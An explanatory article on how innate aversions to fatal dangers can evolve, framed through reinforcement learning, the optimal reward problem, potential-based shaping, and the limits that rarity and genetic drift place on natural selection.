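# Evolved innate aversions and the optimal reward problem

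## Learning within a lifetime and selection across lifetimes

An innate aversion is an inherited tendency to avoid something, or to evaluate it as bad, without having learned to. Biologists study these aversions in animals, and computer scientists study them in simulated populations and in artificial agents that learn by trial and error. Designing such agents raises a closely related question, called the optimal reward problem, of which built-in rewards make a limited learner most successful over its lifetime. Aversions to deadly dangers are puzzling because a young animal that dies walking off a cliff cannot use the experience in later choices, yet many animals avoid dangers they have never met.

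Natural selection can produce caution about dangers that an animal would not survive to learn from. Suppose that animals differ by inheritance in how close to an edge they will go. Those that go too close tend to die young and leave few descendants, so the next generation contains more of the cautious kind, though none of its members has ever fallen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed to this limit of trial and error in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), where he remarked that conditioning "is a fine capacity to have" so long as none of your early errors kills you. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) uses the term "vicarious selector", from Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology, for an inner evaluation that stands in for natural selection by rejecting an action before it can kill. Heylighen's example is the taste that makes an animal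 spit out a bitter berry, which might be poisonous.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

Most computational work on the question uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning by trial and error. As an example, a forager lives on a plateau divided into a grid of squares, with scattered berry bushes and a sheer drop along the eastern side. Its *state* at each moment is whatever it can tell about its situation, such as which square it is on and whether it sees a drop ahead. It then chooses an *action*, either a step in one of four directions or a bite of a berry. Its *policy* is the rule, which may involve chance, that picks an action in each state. After each action it receives a *reward*, a single number, perhaps +1 for a berry and 0 for anything else.

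The learner tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight than immediate ones. It therefore needs a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state or action. A bare square next to a berry bush yields no reward, but it has a high value because reward usually follows soon after the learner reaches it.

Q-learning, a common method, keeps a table of values Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s. After every step it revises one entry:

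Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the step led to, and the maximum is over the actions b available there. The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves, and γ, a number below 1, discounts future rewards. The learner usually takes the action with the highest entry. Occasionally, say one step in ten, it acts at random, because it has no other way to find out what an untried action brings.

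The formula shows why a penalty for a fatal error comes too late. When the forager steps east from the last square of solid ground, a reward of −1,000 for falling would lower one entry in a table that the forager will never use again. A larger penalty would also arrive only with the fall. To protect a creature with one life, an inherited evaluation has to attach to a *cue*, something that the creature can sense before the catastrophe and that tends to go with it, such as the sight of the ground ending.

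In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues compare a reinforcement learner's reward to what psychologists call primary reward. Evolution has hard-wired the effects of primary reward on an animal because they bear on reproductive success. The learner's value function corresponds to secondary reward, which an animal acquires by learning what predicts primary reward. If the sight of a drop is bad in itself from birth, the aversion comes from primary reward, and the forager can then learn to assign a low value to a path that leads to places with a view of the drop. Either can make the forager turn round, so an observer who sees only the turn can't tell which caused it.

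### Two loops

An account of inherited caution therefore needs two processes, one inside the other. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, describe evolution as a slow outer loop that changes the reward function across generations, and learning as a fast inner loop that changes the policy within one life. In outline:

```
start with a population of inherited settings g
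repeat for many generations:
    for each g in the population:
        repeat N times:
            draw an environment E
            build a newborn learner from g     (nothing learned carries over)
            until old age or catastrophe:
                observe, act, receive the reward that g specifies
                update values and policy
            record the fitness F of the whole life
        score of g = average of the recorded F
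    next population = copies of high-scoring g, with small random changes
```

The part that scores one g follows the procedure of Singh and colleagues. They start each life with fresh values, let the learner live in a randomly drawn environment, compute its fitness and average over many lives. The outer search can be genetic, a systematic trial of candidates, or gradient-based meta-learning, which uses calculus instead of mutation. Selection can also happen without a computed score. In the simulations that Kanagawa and Doya (2025) describe in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, agents gain and lose energy, breed when they have plenty and die when they run out, so selection happens through births and deaths.

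Fitness and reward are separate quantities in this scheme. If the forager's fitness is the number of berries it eats in its life, the calculation needs no separate penalty for a fatal fall, because a dead forager eats nothing more. The reward can be different, such as a small penalty each time the forager sees the edge, and the outer search will keep that reward if foragers who have it eat more berries. Singh and colleagues likewise treat the learner's discount factor, γ, as a property of the agent that plays no part in calculating fitness.

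In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, newborns inherit the weights of their parents' reward function, with some mutation, but nothing their parents learned. Each starts with a randomly initialised neural network and must learn to move from scratch, so if descendants avoid predators, it cannot be because they inherited what their parents learned. Learning can still influence which genes spread, and over generations a habit that every individual first had to learn may become innate without any direct inheritance of learned traits. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

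### One life and many restarts

Cliffs are a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, but in the usual version a fall doesn't end the agent's learning. An agent that steps over the edge loses 100 points and returns to the start with its table of values intact, so after enough falls it learns where the edge is. Each attempt is called an *episode*. A programmer may say that the agent dies at the end of an episode, but for the purposes of learning, its lifetime continues across many episodes, and it learns from each fall.

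The exercise also shows that the habits of an agent that can restart would be dangerous for a creature with only one life. Q-learning typically settles on the shortest route, which runs along the rim, and keeps exploring. If one step in ten is random and one random step in four goes east, the forager has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step along the rim. Even if it made no other mistakes, its chance of surviving 100 such steps would be 0.975^100, or about 8%.

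Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that theory in the field typically assumes either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent starts again at the beginning of each episode. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested learners with and without such restarts by having a simulated robot arm learn to reposition objects on a table. As the targets moved closer to the table's edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object irretrievably out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95 for learners that were never reset, but stayed at zero for learners that restarted each episode. When a shelf just below the edge kept fallen objects within the arm's reach, objects left the table as often as before but no run ended with the object irretrievable, so the failures came from irreversibility and not from a harder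 task. *CRONOS* (2026), another robotics benchmark, also found that resets helped. Learning reached a 64% success rate when the experimenters reset every unrecoverable scene at each change of task, and 14% when they did not.

The same arithmetic applies to a robot arm that is trapped but still running and to an animal that has died. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of disaster at successive steps, the chance of having escaped it after t steps is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₜ). Shaik and Venkataraman point out that this product shrinks to zero if the risk per step never drops below some fixed positive amount. A learner can keep the product above zero by reducing its risk quickly enough, but the factors from the steps before it had learned anything stay in the product. A *danger prior* is any inherited setting that improves those early factors by lowering the chance of entering a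 hazard before the individual has evidence about it.

Even a very clever learner cannot, in general, do without innate aversions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A newcomer must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can observe nothing beforehand that distinguishes them. No learning rule can therefore guarantee a good outcome. Theorists avoid this problem by assuming that errors are recoverable, giving the agent prior knowledge, or letting it ask for help. Inherited aversions provide prior knowledge, and parents provide help when they pull their young back from an edge.

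Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a stronger result about agents guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour eventually in every computable environment. Such an agent must keep trying everything. Unless its environment offers near-maximal reward forever, it therefore ends up, with probability 1, either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning no longer able to reach its own destruction. The proof covers agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. A creature born wary of cliffs has ruled some out, so it would do badly in an environment where jumping off cliffs is rewarded. That is a sensible trade-off if its lineage has never lived in one.

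Engineers sometimes use "single life" more loosely. *You Only Live Once* (2022) defines single-life reinforcement learning as one long trial with no resets or human intervention, and finds that methods built for episodes do poorly there because they recover slowly from mistakes. But the agent begins with data from a related environment. For example, a robot searching a burning building may have practised finding things there before the fire. An animal with no such prior experience has to rely on what it inherits.

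### Three places for a danger prior

The forager might inherit a *reward function* that makes the sight of the drop bad. Suppose it receives −1 whenever it stands on the rim, the last square of solid ground, and that all its values start at zero. The first time it steps east onto the rim, the value of that step falls to −0.5 (with α at one half), and from then on it prefers other directions. But it is already on the rim, where all four moves look equally good and one of them kills. The forager learns from the reward only by experiencing it, so the cue has to begin at a survivable distance. If the −1 starts three eastward steps from the fall, the chance that the forager goes straight over after its first warning is 1 in 64, compared with 1 in 4 from the rim. (Wandering sideways adds some risk in both cases.) The advantage of inheriting a reward function is that the forager can still learn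 which routes are safe on a plateau that no ancestor ever saw.

The prior can instead take the form of *starting values or a starting policy*. The newborn's table then already holds −10 for "step east from the rim", so the forager avoids the step the first time it sees the drop. Random exploratory steps are chosen without using the table, so the 2.5% risk remains. Learning can also weaken the aversion. Berries near the edge raise the values of the squares around them, and in a neural network, where one set of weights serves many situations, an update for one situation can also change the response to the drop. Starting values also interact with the reward. Singh and colleagues found that a slightly negative reward for being hungry made their agents explore efficiently, because starting values near zero were then optimistic by comparison and the agents favored actions they had not yet tried,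 which on a plateau with a cliff include the step east.

Last, the forager can inherit a *fixed reflex*. When its eyes register a drop within one step, its legs move back, regardless of its values. This stops the random step too, and no experience can erase it. But the reflex also keeps the forager from ever reaching the berries on the rim, and it will stop the forager from crossing a safe bridge. An outer search can therefore improve the forager by weakening a reflex as well as by installing one. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of small wheeled robots, the designers set the weight of obstacle detection on avoidance to 0.9 by hand, and evolution lowered it in all three runs, to 0.79, 0.53 and 0.61.

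These arrangements produce different behaviour. A forager with only an aversive reward goes near the edge at first, then learns to stay away. One with good starting values stays back from the outset, but its caution may fade. A reflex needs no practice and doesn't fade with it. Real animals may well combine these arrangements. In Heylighen's example of the bitter berry, spitting it out could be a reflex, and the bad taste could also teach the animal to avoid that bush.

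### Never met by the individual, never met by any ancestor

The question is whether an outer search that works only through the success of whole lifetimes can give an individual an aversion to a catastrophe it has never experienced. An experiment bears on this question only if its subject has never been restarted after a death with its memory intact, had a near miss, or watched others suffer the catastrophe. Otherwise, the subject may have acquired its caution through ordinary learning.

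"Never experienced" can mean new to the individual or new to its whole ancestral population. Cliffs are new to a forager hatched this spring, but its ancestral population met them, so selection can prepare it for them. The forager's direct ancestors all lived long enough to breed, so the selection pressure came from their neighbours who did not. Selection cannot work in the same way on a danger that no member of that population ever met, because the danger never reduced anyone's number of descendants. Some new dangers happen to carry an old cue. A forager born wary of drops will probably stop at the edge of a quarry dug last year, although no forager has ever seen a quarry. The same forager will walk into a hollow where an odourless gas has collected for the first time, because the gas gives no such cue.

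## Which reward function serves a limited learner best

The best built-in reward for the forager depends on the plateau it lives on, but also on how it learns, what it can sense and how long it lives. Singh and colleagues combine all of these in one definition:

r* = argmax over r in R of 𝔼[ F(h) ], where E ~ P(E) and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩

A is the agent, meaning everything about the learner except its reward: its senses, memory, learning rule and settings such as the step size α. r is a candidate reward function, and R is the set of all reward functions that the agent can represent. E is an environment drawn from the distribution P(E). For the forager, P(E) might cover plateaus with bushes and cliffs in different places. When agent A lives in E and learns from reward r, it produces a history h, the full record of what it sensed and did from birth to death. The same r and E can produce different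 histories because exploration involves chance. F(h) is the fitness of that history, 𝔼 averages it over environments and over the luck within each life, and "argmax" picks the r with the highest average fitness.

The agent never observes F, and r affects the score only through the agent's behaviour. Two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour therefore get the same score, however much the rewards they assign differ.

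The benchmark is the *fitness-based reward*, whose total over a life equals the fitness of that life. It gives the forager 1 for each berry and nothing for anything else. Singh and colleagues require R to contain this reward. Since r* is the reward in R that yields the highest expected fitness, it never does worse than the fitness-based reward. Sorg (2011) points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that this guarantee holds only if the search includes the fitness-based reward. That condition may fail for animals. No animal has a sense organ for the number of its surviving grandchildren, so natural selection may have had only rewards for things like food, warmth and pain to choose from.

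### An illustration with two options

An example with invented numbers illustrates how far the best reward can differ from fitness. A learner lives for at most 1,000 steps, and its fitness is the total payoff it collects. At each step it chooses between a safe option, which gives a payoff of 1, and a risky option, which gives 1.2 but kills the learner with probability 0.02. A learner that always takes the safe option collects 1,000, while one that always takes the risky option lives for 50 steps on average and collects about 60.

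Now suppose the learner's reward is the payoff itself, and it chooses whichever option has had the higher average payoff. It remembers only the steps it survived, and every risky step it survived had a payoff of 1.2. After trying both options, it therefore settles on the risky one and soon dies. More experience doesn't help, because that experience can't include a death.

Suppose the risky option has a sour smell, and the outer search gives the learner an innate penalty, c, whenever it takes an option with that smell. The risky option now brings a reward of 1.2 − c. If c is above 0.2, this is less than the safe option's reward of 1, so the learner goes back to the safe option after trying the risky one once, and faces the 2% risk of death only that one time.

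At the start of life, a 0.02 chance of losing nearly 1,000 steps is an expected loss of about 20, much larger than 0.2. But the penalty only has to be large enough to change the learner's choice, so penalties of 0.3 and 20 produce the same behaviour, and the outer search scores them equally.

That changes if the smell has a second source. Suppose that on some steps the alternative to the safe option is a harmless food that smells just as sour and is worth 1.5. The learner can tell the food from the risky option by sight and keeps a separate average for each, but its reward function responds only to the smell. A penalty above 0.5 makes the food less rewarding than the safe option, so the learner chooses the safe option over the better food every time. The best penalty therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.5.

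If the harmless food were worth only 1.1, no penalty could put the risky option below the safe one and keep the food above it. The outer search would then have to weigh taking the risky option against refusing the food. If every step offered either the food or the risky option, a penalty would help only if the risky option appeared on more than about one step in a hundred. Below that, losing the food would be worse than the deaths.

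The best reward also depends on A. Suppose the learner explores by choosing at random on one step in ten. It then takes the risky option on one step in twenty even with the penalty in place, and its expected total is about 640. That is ten times what it would collect without the penalty, but well short of 1,000. No reward function can close the gap, because the random choices don't depend on reward. Changing how the learner explores would help more.

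### Why only limited learners gain

The innate penalty makes up for knowledge that the learner lacks and cannot safely acquire. An agent that knew the odds and could calculate with them would not need it. Rewarded by payoff alone, that agent would take the safe option for 990 steps and switch to the risky one for the last ten, when dying would forfeit little future payoff. It would collect about 1,001.

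Sorg generalises the argument. Of all the possible rules for choosing the next action from the history so far, one achieves the highest expected fitness. An agent without limits can follow that rule when its reward is fitness, because maximising its reward then also maximises its fitness, so no other reward can improve on it. A reward function other than fitness can therefore raise fitness only if something stops the agent from making the most of the fitness-based one. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, describe such a reward as mitigating the agent's limits. It closes part of the fitness gap between a limited agent that pursues fitness directly and an unlimited one.

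"Without limits" is a strong condition because the best possible rule already reflects the environments in P(E), including which ones contain cliffs. A newborn with unlimited computing power but no such prior knowledge would still be limited in Sorg's sense, as the "Heaven or Hell" problem shows.

The best reward depends on the learner's limits. A chess program that cannot look far enough ahead to see a win may play better if it also receives a reward for taking the opponent's queen. An agent that cannot see food from a distance may do better with a reward for going where it has not been lately. Sorg also suggests punishing an agent for entering situations it models badly, and compares the resulting motive to anxiety. This penalty could keep an agent away from dangers it has no specific cue for, if they tend to occur in places it finds hard to predict.

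When a learner's life is short, the best reward function can even rank two foods in the wrong order. Sorg placed a Q-learning agent in a small grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. A worm was worth 0.04 and a fish 1, but to catch a fish the agent had to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Learning to do this took about 12,000 steps. Sorg searched for the best reward function separately for lives of different lengths, from 1,000 steps to 50,000. For lives between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function made worms highly rewarding and fish very unpleasant. The agent had time to learn to fish but not to make up for what it lost while learning, so it did better when its reward discouraged fishing. From 26,000 steps upward, the best reward function made fish rewarding and worms unpleasant, which kept the agent from eating its bait. An agent whose reward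 kept the true ranking of fish above worms did not benefit from fishing until its life reached about 40,000 steps.

The shorter-lived agents avoided fish, even though fish were harmless and the best food in the grid. An innate aversion is therefore not in itself evidence of a past danger, although an observer who watched one of these agents might well conclude that the fish were poisonous.

These comparisons leave out the computing time needed to find the reward. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) uses the term *weak mitigation* for the case in which a better reward than the fitness-based one exists, however it was found. *Strong mitigation* is harder to achieve, because an agent with a fixed amount of computing time must do better by using part of it to search for a good reward than by using all of it to plan with the original one. Bratman and colleagues built agents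 with a critic, which keeps adjusting the reward, and an actor, which plans its moves with that reward.

In the board game Othello, the critic nearly doubled the time needed for each move at the most demanding settings, but agents with a critic still played better than conventional agents that used the same time per move. In a small grid world, agents with a critic did better when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, conventional agents did better, and the deepest planners among them acted optimally.

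Weak mitigation is the relevant standard for an animal born with an aversion, because the animal inherits its reward function and doesn't have to search for it. Its lineage has already done the search, and every later generation benefits. A critic that works within one life could not replace inheritance where the danger is fatal. It too would learn only from the steps the animal survived, so in the two-option illustration it would detect nothing wrong with the risky option.

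### Evolved desires and fears

Economists have reached a parallel result about human motives. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people have tastes and fears when a desire for descendants alone would seem to match what selection favors. In their model, an individual can accept or reject an option, such as a meal that is risky to obtain. The probability of success, meaning survival to reproduce, is p if the individual accepts and q if the individual rejects. The individual sees only noisy signals of p and q, and uses the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate, even though some signals are more reliable than others.

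Success brings a utility of 1. The act of accepting brings an additional utility y, which can be positive, like a pleasant taste, or negative, like fear. Let δ be the estimate of p minus the estimate of q. The individual accepts if y + δ is above zero. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that fitness is highest when

𝔼[ p − q | δ = −y ] = 0

The individual is exactly undecided when δ = −y. If accepting is better on average in those cases, a slightly higher y would turn some mistaken refusals into acceptances and raise fitness. If rejecting is better, a slightly lower y would help. At the best y, neither change raises fitness. A utility for success alone, with y = 0, is best only if the two options are actually equally good, on average, whenever the individual judges them equal.

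The size of the correction depends on the error in close decisions, which can differ from the average error. In one of their examples, the individual perceives p exactly, and p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The true q is always one third, but the individual's estimate of it is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the two estimates tie, p averages one half, so accepting is better by one sixth, and an individual who cared only about success would refuse too often. The best y is one third. In another example, the estimates of both options are right on average, yet the best y is negative, a built-in reluctance. Similarly, in the two-option illustration, the smallest penalty that works is 0.2, the margin by which the learner misjudges the risky option, while the harm from the danger itself is about 20.

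Sorg calls the benefit of optimal rewards for limited agents the computational counterpart of this idea. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract from Simon Fraser University, describes a more favourable case, in which evolution builds in the knowledge that food is good, the individual supplies local knowledge such as where the food is, and the two together can produce the best possible choice. Samuelson and Swinkels consider individuals who misjudge what they see, so their built-in utility also has to correct mistakes.

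Samuelson and Swinkels argue that the dangers we evolved to fear should depend on which mistakes we can discover in time. Suppose that a swamp with venomous snakes kills one visitor in 1,000 and the others notice nothing, while a poisonous mushroom kills two in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is twice as deadly per exposure, but someone who wrongly believes it is safe will almost certainly fall ill, recognise the mistake and stop, so their total risk is about 0.2%. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no warning and has a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that evolution should make people fear things "whose danger we may underestimate without discovering our error before they kill us". They add that such a fear should persist even when a person has been told that this particular swamp contains no snakes,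 because its function is to override such beliefs.

They also note that a single built-in utility often has to serve in situations where the individual makes different errors, as one penalty on the sour smell had to serve for both a deadly option and a harmless food. Selection then favours a utility that depends on a further cue. A hunter may judge the dangers of a particular hunt fairly well but judge badly whether it is safe to skip a meal, so a steak he can see and smell should be harder to refuse than an animal he has yet to hunt. In the illustration, if a second cue accompanied only the deadly option, any penalty above 0.2 on that cue would protect the learner without making it give up any food.

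### Shaping rewards and starting values

Engineers often add rewards for a different purpose, to speed up learning without changing what the agent finally learns to do. Carelessly chosen rewards can change it anyway. Sorg recounts an experiment in which a simulated cyclist received a small bonus for riding towards its goal, but no penalty for riding away, and learned to ride in circles.

A method called *potential-based shaping* prevents this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives an extra reward for each move from s to s′:

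F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here F means the extra reward for a single move, not fitness. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve optimal policies.

This is because the agent gets back whatever it loses. Suppose the rim of the cliff has a potential of −10, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. The forager receives −9.9 when it steps onto the rim and +10 when it steps back, and after discounting the two cancel exactly. A step over the edge would also earn +10, so the extra reward doesn't favor retreating over the fatal move. An innate penalty isn't given back this way, so it can change the learner's lasting preferences, as the penalty on the sour smell does.

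Shaping therefore preserves the optimal policy, but the forager may die before learning it. The guarantee does not depend on the agent, whereas r* is defined for a particular agent. Sorg reports that for some agents and environments, even the best potential-based reward performs worse than the optimal reward.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing a Q-learner's starting values. Suppose one Q-learner starts with values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward, while another starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward. If both have the same experience, every update changes their values by the same amount, because the potentials enter the first learner's calculation through the reward and the second's through its stored values. Their values for state s therefore always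 differ by Φ(s). Because this difference is the same for every action in a given state, learners that choose by comparing actions behave identically.

A potential on states therefore can't steer the first choice, since it raises or lowers the values of all the actions in a state equally. A later extension of the method lets the potential depend on the action as well, so it can discourage a particular action from the start, as the −10 in the newborn forager's table does.

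Such a starting value protects the forager before its first encounter with the cue, which a penalty in the reward does not. How long the protection lasts depends on the danger. In a simple table, the aversion to a step that always kills lasts for life, because no forager survives to revise the entry. If a step usually goes well, experience gradually removes the aversion.

In the two-option illustration, suppose the risky option has a starting value of −10 and no penalty, and the learner tries it occasionally in random exploration. With a step size of 0.1, each try the learner survives moves the value a tenth of the remaining distance to 1.2, so the value passes 1 after 39 such tries. The learner has a 45% chance of living that long, and if it does, it begins to choose the risky option on purpose. If the reward also includes a penalty of 0.3, the value rises only towards 0.9, and the learner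 never comes to prefer the risky option, however often it survives. The starting value protects the learner at the first encounter and the penalty maintains that protection, so a lineage could gain from inheriting both. Similarly, every uneventful crossing of the swamp would weaken a fear that consisted only of a starting value, so the lasting fear that Samuelson and Swinkels predict would need a source that experience cannot overwrite.

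### Whether the definition has any content

A sceptic can object that this merely restates "whatever works best", since the definition counts a reward function as optimal if it leads to the most fitness. The objection is fair when applied to the inequality, because r* does at least as well as the fitness-based reward by the definition of "maximum", and no experiment could have shown otherwise.

But claims about r* can be false once the agent, the environments, the fitness measure and the candidate rewards are specified. In the illustration with the 1.5 food, it would be wrong to say that the best penalty is 0.1 or 0.6. We can also use the mitigation argument to predict when a special reward will help. In a foraging simulation, Sorg, Singh and Lewis varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. A tailored reward helped at intermediate depths, but not at depth 0, where the agent acted at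 random, or at depth 8 and beyond, where it could plan all the way to its food. Neither this pattern nor the penalty on fish can be derived from the phrase "whatever works best" alone.

The objection is stronger against explanations of living animals. Nobody knows in detail which environments human ancestors lived in or how they learned, and a theorist who is free to choose both can make almost any aversion optimal. Samuelson and Swinkels knew that people fear snakes more than mushrooms before they explained it, and they made up the probabilities. But their argument also implies that, for other dangers, innate fear should be strongest where a mistake gives no survivable warning and weaker where it usually brings pain or sickness first. To test this, a researcher would have to measure how often each danger gives a warning without using people's fear of it as a guide.

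Even a correct calculation of r* would not show that evolution reaches it. The definition of r* compares exact averages, but natural selection acts on a finite number of lives, and a sufficiently rare hazard may kill nobody among them.

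## How rare a danger can be before selection misses it

Let p be the fraction of careless foragers that a hazard kills before they breed. A perfect aversion would save all of them, but it also has a cost, because a forager that stays away from the rim gives up the berries there. If that costs it a fraction c of its offspring, careful foragers leave 1 − c offspring for every 1 − p that careless ones leave. Their relative advantage is

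s = (1 − c)/(1 − p) − 1 ≈ p − c

Selection can favor an aversion to a hazard that kills one forager in 1,000 only if the aversion reduces a forager's lifetime reproduction by less than about a thousandth.

For selection to act on a danger, the danger has to be common per lifetime but can be rare per encounter, because small risks add up, as they do for someone who keeps crossing the snake-infested swamp. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet, André and colleagues (2021) simulated agents that had to choose a partner to cooperate with, when most of the partners they met refused every offer. As willing partners became rarer, a standard reinforcement-learning method did much worse, while an evolutionary search did as well as before. But Ecoffet and colleagues lengthened the episodes in proportion, so an agent could still expect 100 chances to meet a willing partner. The result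 therefore doesn't show that evolution can handle events that are rare per lifetime, and the events it covers were opportunities to cooperate rather than deadly dangers.

### Selection against luck

Even an aversion with no drawbacks may fail to spread if its advantage is small. Some careful foragers starve in a bad winter and some careless ones find a rich valley, so the share of careful foragers rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cliffs. Biologists call these random changes *genetic drift*.

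In a hypothetical population of 1,000 foragers on a plateau, half are careful, and each inherits its level of caution from a single parent. If the aversion has an advantage of 0.1%, selection raises the careful share by about 0.025 percentage points per generation, while luck typically moves it about 1.6 points up or down. Because the ups and downs partly cancel, luck's typical total effect grows only with the square root of time, and selection's total effect would match it after about 4,000 generations. But luck alone would usually make one type universal before then, after about 1,400 generations on average. With 100,000 foragers, selection's effect matches luck's after only about 40 generations, and luck alone would take about 140,000 generations on average to eliminate either type.

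As a rule of thumb, selection is weak when the advantage is smaller than one divided by the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. The effective size is normally smaller than a head count because some individuals never breed and populations sometimes crash. The geneticist Michael Lynch calls this limit on selection the drift barrier, though the transition is gradual.

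A larger population makes selection more reliable, but a new aversion begins in a single individual and can easily disappear with it. According to *The distribution of fitness effects during adaptive walks*, a beneficial mutation well above the barrier has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone. For an advantage of 0.1%, the chance is one in 500, so the same aversion may have to arise hundreds of times before it spreads. Near the barrier, the chance falls to that of a mutation with no effect.

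### An artificial search with 480 genomes

Artificial searches often use small populations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (Grbic and Risi, 2020) used 480 genomes, tested each on four goals, and let the best tenth become parents. We can keep these numbers, treat each test as a lifetime, and replace the paper's common hazards with one that kills a careless learner in one lifetime out of 1,000. A fatal lifetime scores zero.

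If every genome is careless, the 1,920 lifetimes in a generation include about two deaths on average, and 15% of generations have none. A given genome has a 0.4% chance (1 − 0.999⁴) of meeting the hazard. Genomes that don't meet it score as they would if it did not exist, so nearly all careless genomes look as good as careful ones.

A death lowers a genome's score by about a quarter, which will normally keep it out of the top tenth. But nine in ten genomes miss the top tenth anyway, so the hazard changes which genomes become parents only about once in five generations. Because only 48 genomes breed, the effective population size is about 50, and an advantage has to reach about 2% to outweigh luck. An aversion with no drawbacks raises a genome's chance of becoming a parent by only 0.4%.

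An aversion, by contrast, reduces foraging in every lifetime. If the reduction is 1% and luck gives the genomes' scores a standard deviation of 5%, a genome with the aversion has about a 7% chance of reaching the top tenth, compared with 10% for one without it. Because the search picks only the top scorers, a 1% loss in foraging becomes a disadvantage of about 30% in selection, which far outweighs the 0.4%.

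Judged by average fitness, the search is right to leave out the aversion in this case, since careful genomes average 0.990 and careless ones 0.999. If the aversion lowered fitness by only 0.05%, careful genomes would average higher than careless ones. The optimal reward function would then include the aversion, but the search would probably miss it.

More testing helps, but slowly. If a danger kills in one lifetime in 1,000, the chance of seeing no death in n lifetimes is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 lifetimes. (For a danger that kills with probability p per lifetime, the number needed is about 3/p.) Testing every genome for 3,000 lifetimes would take 1.44 million lifetimes per generation instead of 1,920, and would still give only a good chance of seeing at least one death. If the scores of single lifetimes vary by 10%, a researcher would need roughly 80,000 lifetimes with the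 aversion and 80,000 without it to detect its benefit in the average score, even if the aversion had no drawbacks.

Natural selection acts on a gene through all the individuals that carry it. When thousands carry the same gene, they encounter a rare hazard many times between them, even though most never encounter it themselves. A large population can therefore evolve an aversion to something that kills very few of its members.

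### The price of a false alarm

Much of what an aversion costs comes from false alarms. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why a well-adjusted defence should produce many of them. An animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing costs C_R whether or not the lion is there. Staying costs nothing if there is no lion and C_D if there is one. If the probability of a lion is p_D, staying costs p_D × C_D on average, so fleeing is better when

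p_D > C_R / C_D

In Nesse's example, fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equal to 10,000, so the animal should flee from a noise whenever the chance that a lion made it is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of these flights will be false alarms and that this is normal. That figure applies only to noises right at the threshold. When a lion is a more likely source of the noise, a smaller share of flights are false alarms. The 1% threshold assumes that fleeing always works. If it saved the animal only half the time, the threshold would double to 2%.

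The same reasoning gives a minimum standard for an inherited cue. Let a fraction π of encounters be dangerous, and let the cue appear in a fraction h of the dangerous encounters and a fraction f of the harmless ones. Responding to the cue pays if what it saves in dangerous encounters exceeds what it wastes in harmless ones:

π h (C_D − C_R) > (1 − π) f C_R

If one encounter in 10,000 is dangerous and the losses are the same as in the lion example, h has to be at least 101 times f. Although a vague cue may be good enough for a common danger, a rare danger needs a cue that seldom appears without it. The sight of the ground ending is one such cue.

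If the cliff would kill one careless forager in 1,000, and each false alarm reduces a forager's lifetime reproduction by one ten-thousandth, then ten false alarms per life cancel out the benefit of the aversion. That is 10,000 false alarms for each life saved. An inherited readiness to learn about a cue, known as preparedness, could reduce reproduction less than a full aversion if it leaves the animal free to ignore the cue until something unpleasant happens.

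Natural selection won't set an animal's alarm threshold exactly. A forager that has 15 false alarms in its life instead of 10 would lose 0.05% of its offspring overall, and selection against that loss would be weak in any population with an effective size below 2,000. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* explains that a trait's average wanders within a range that depends on the balance between selection and drift. An animal may therefore be somewhat too nervous or too calm even if this has no hidden benefit.

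### Dangers that strike relatives together

Falls from a cliff kill foragers one at a time, but a flood can drown a whole family in one night, so a different average matters for floods.

In a hypothetical population of birds that nest beside a river, each low-nesting bird leaves one surviving daughter in an ordinary generation. Each high-nesting bird leaves 0.85 in every generation because nesting high takes extra work. Once in ten generations, a flood destroys 90% of the low nests, so low nesters average 0.91 daughters per generation, still more than the high nesters' 0.85. But the high nesters decline more slowly, because the effects of successive generations multiply rather than add. Over ten generations with one flood, 1,000 low nesters shrink to 100 (1⁹ × 0.1), while 1,000 high nesters shrink to 197 (0.85¹⁰).

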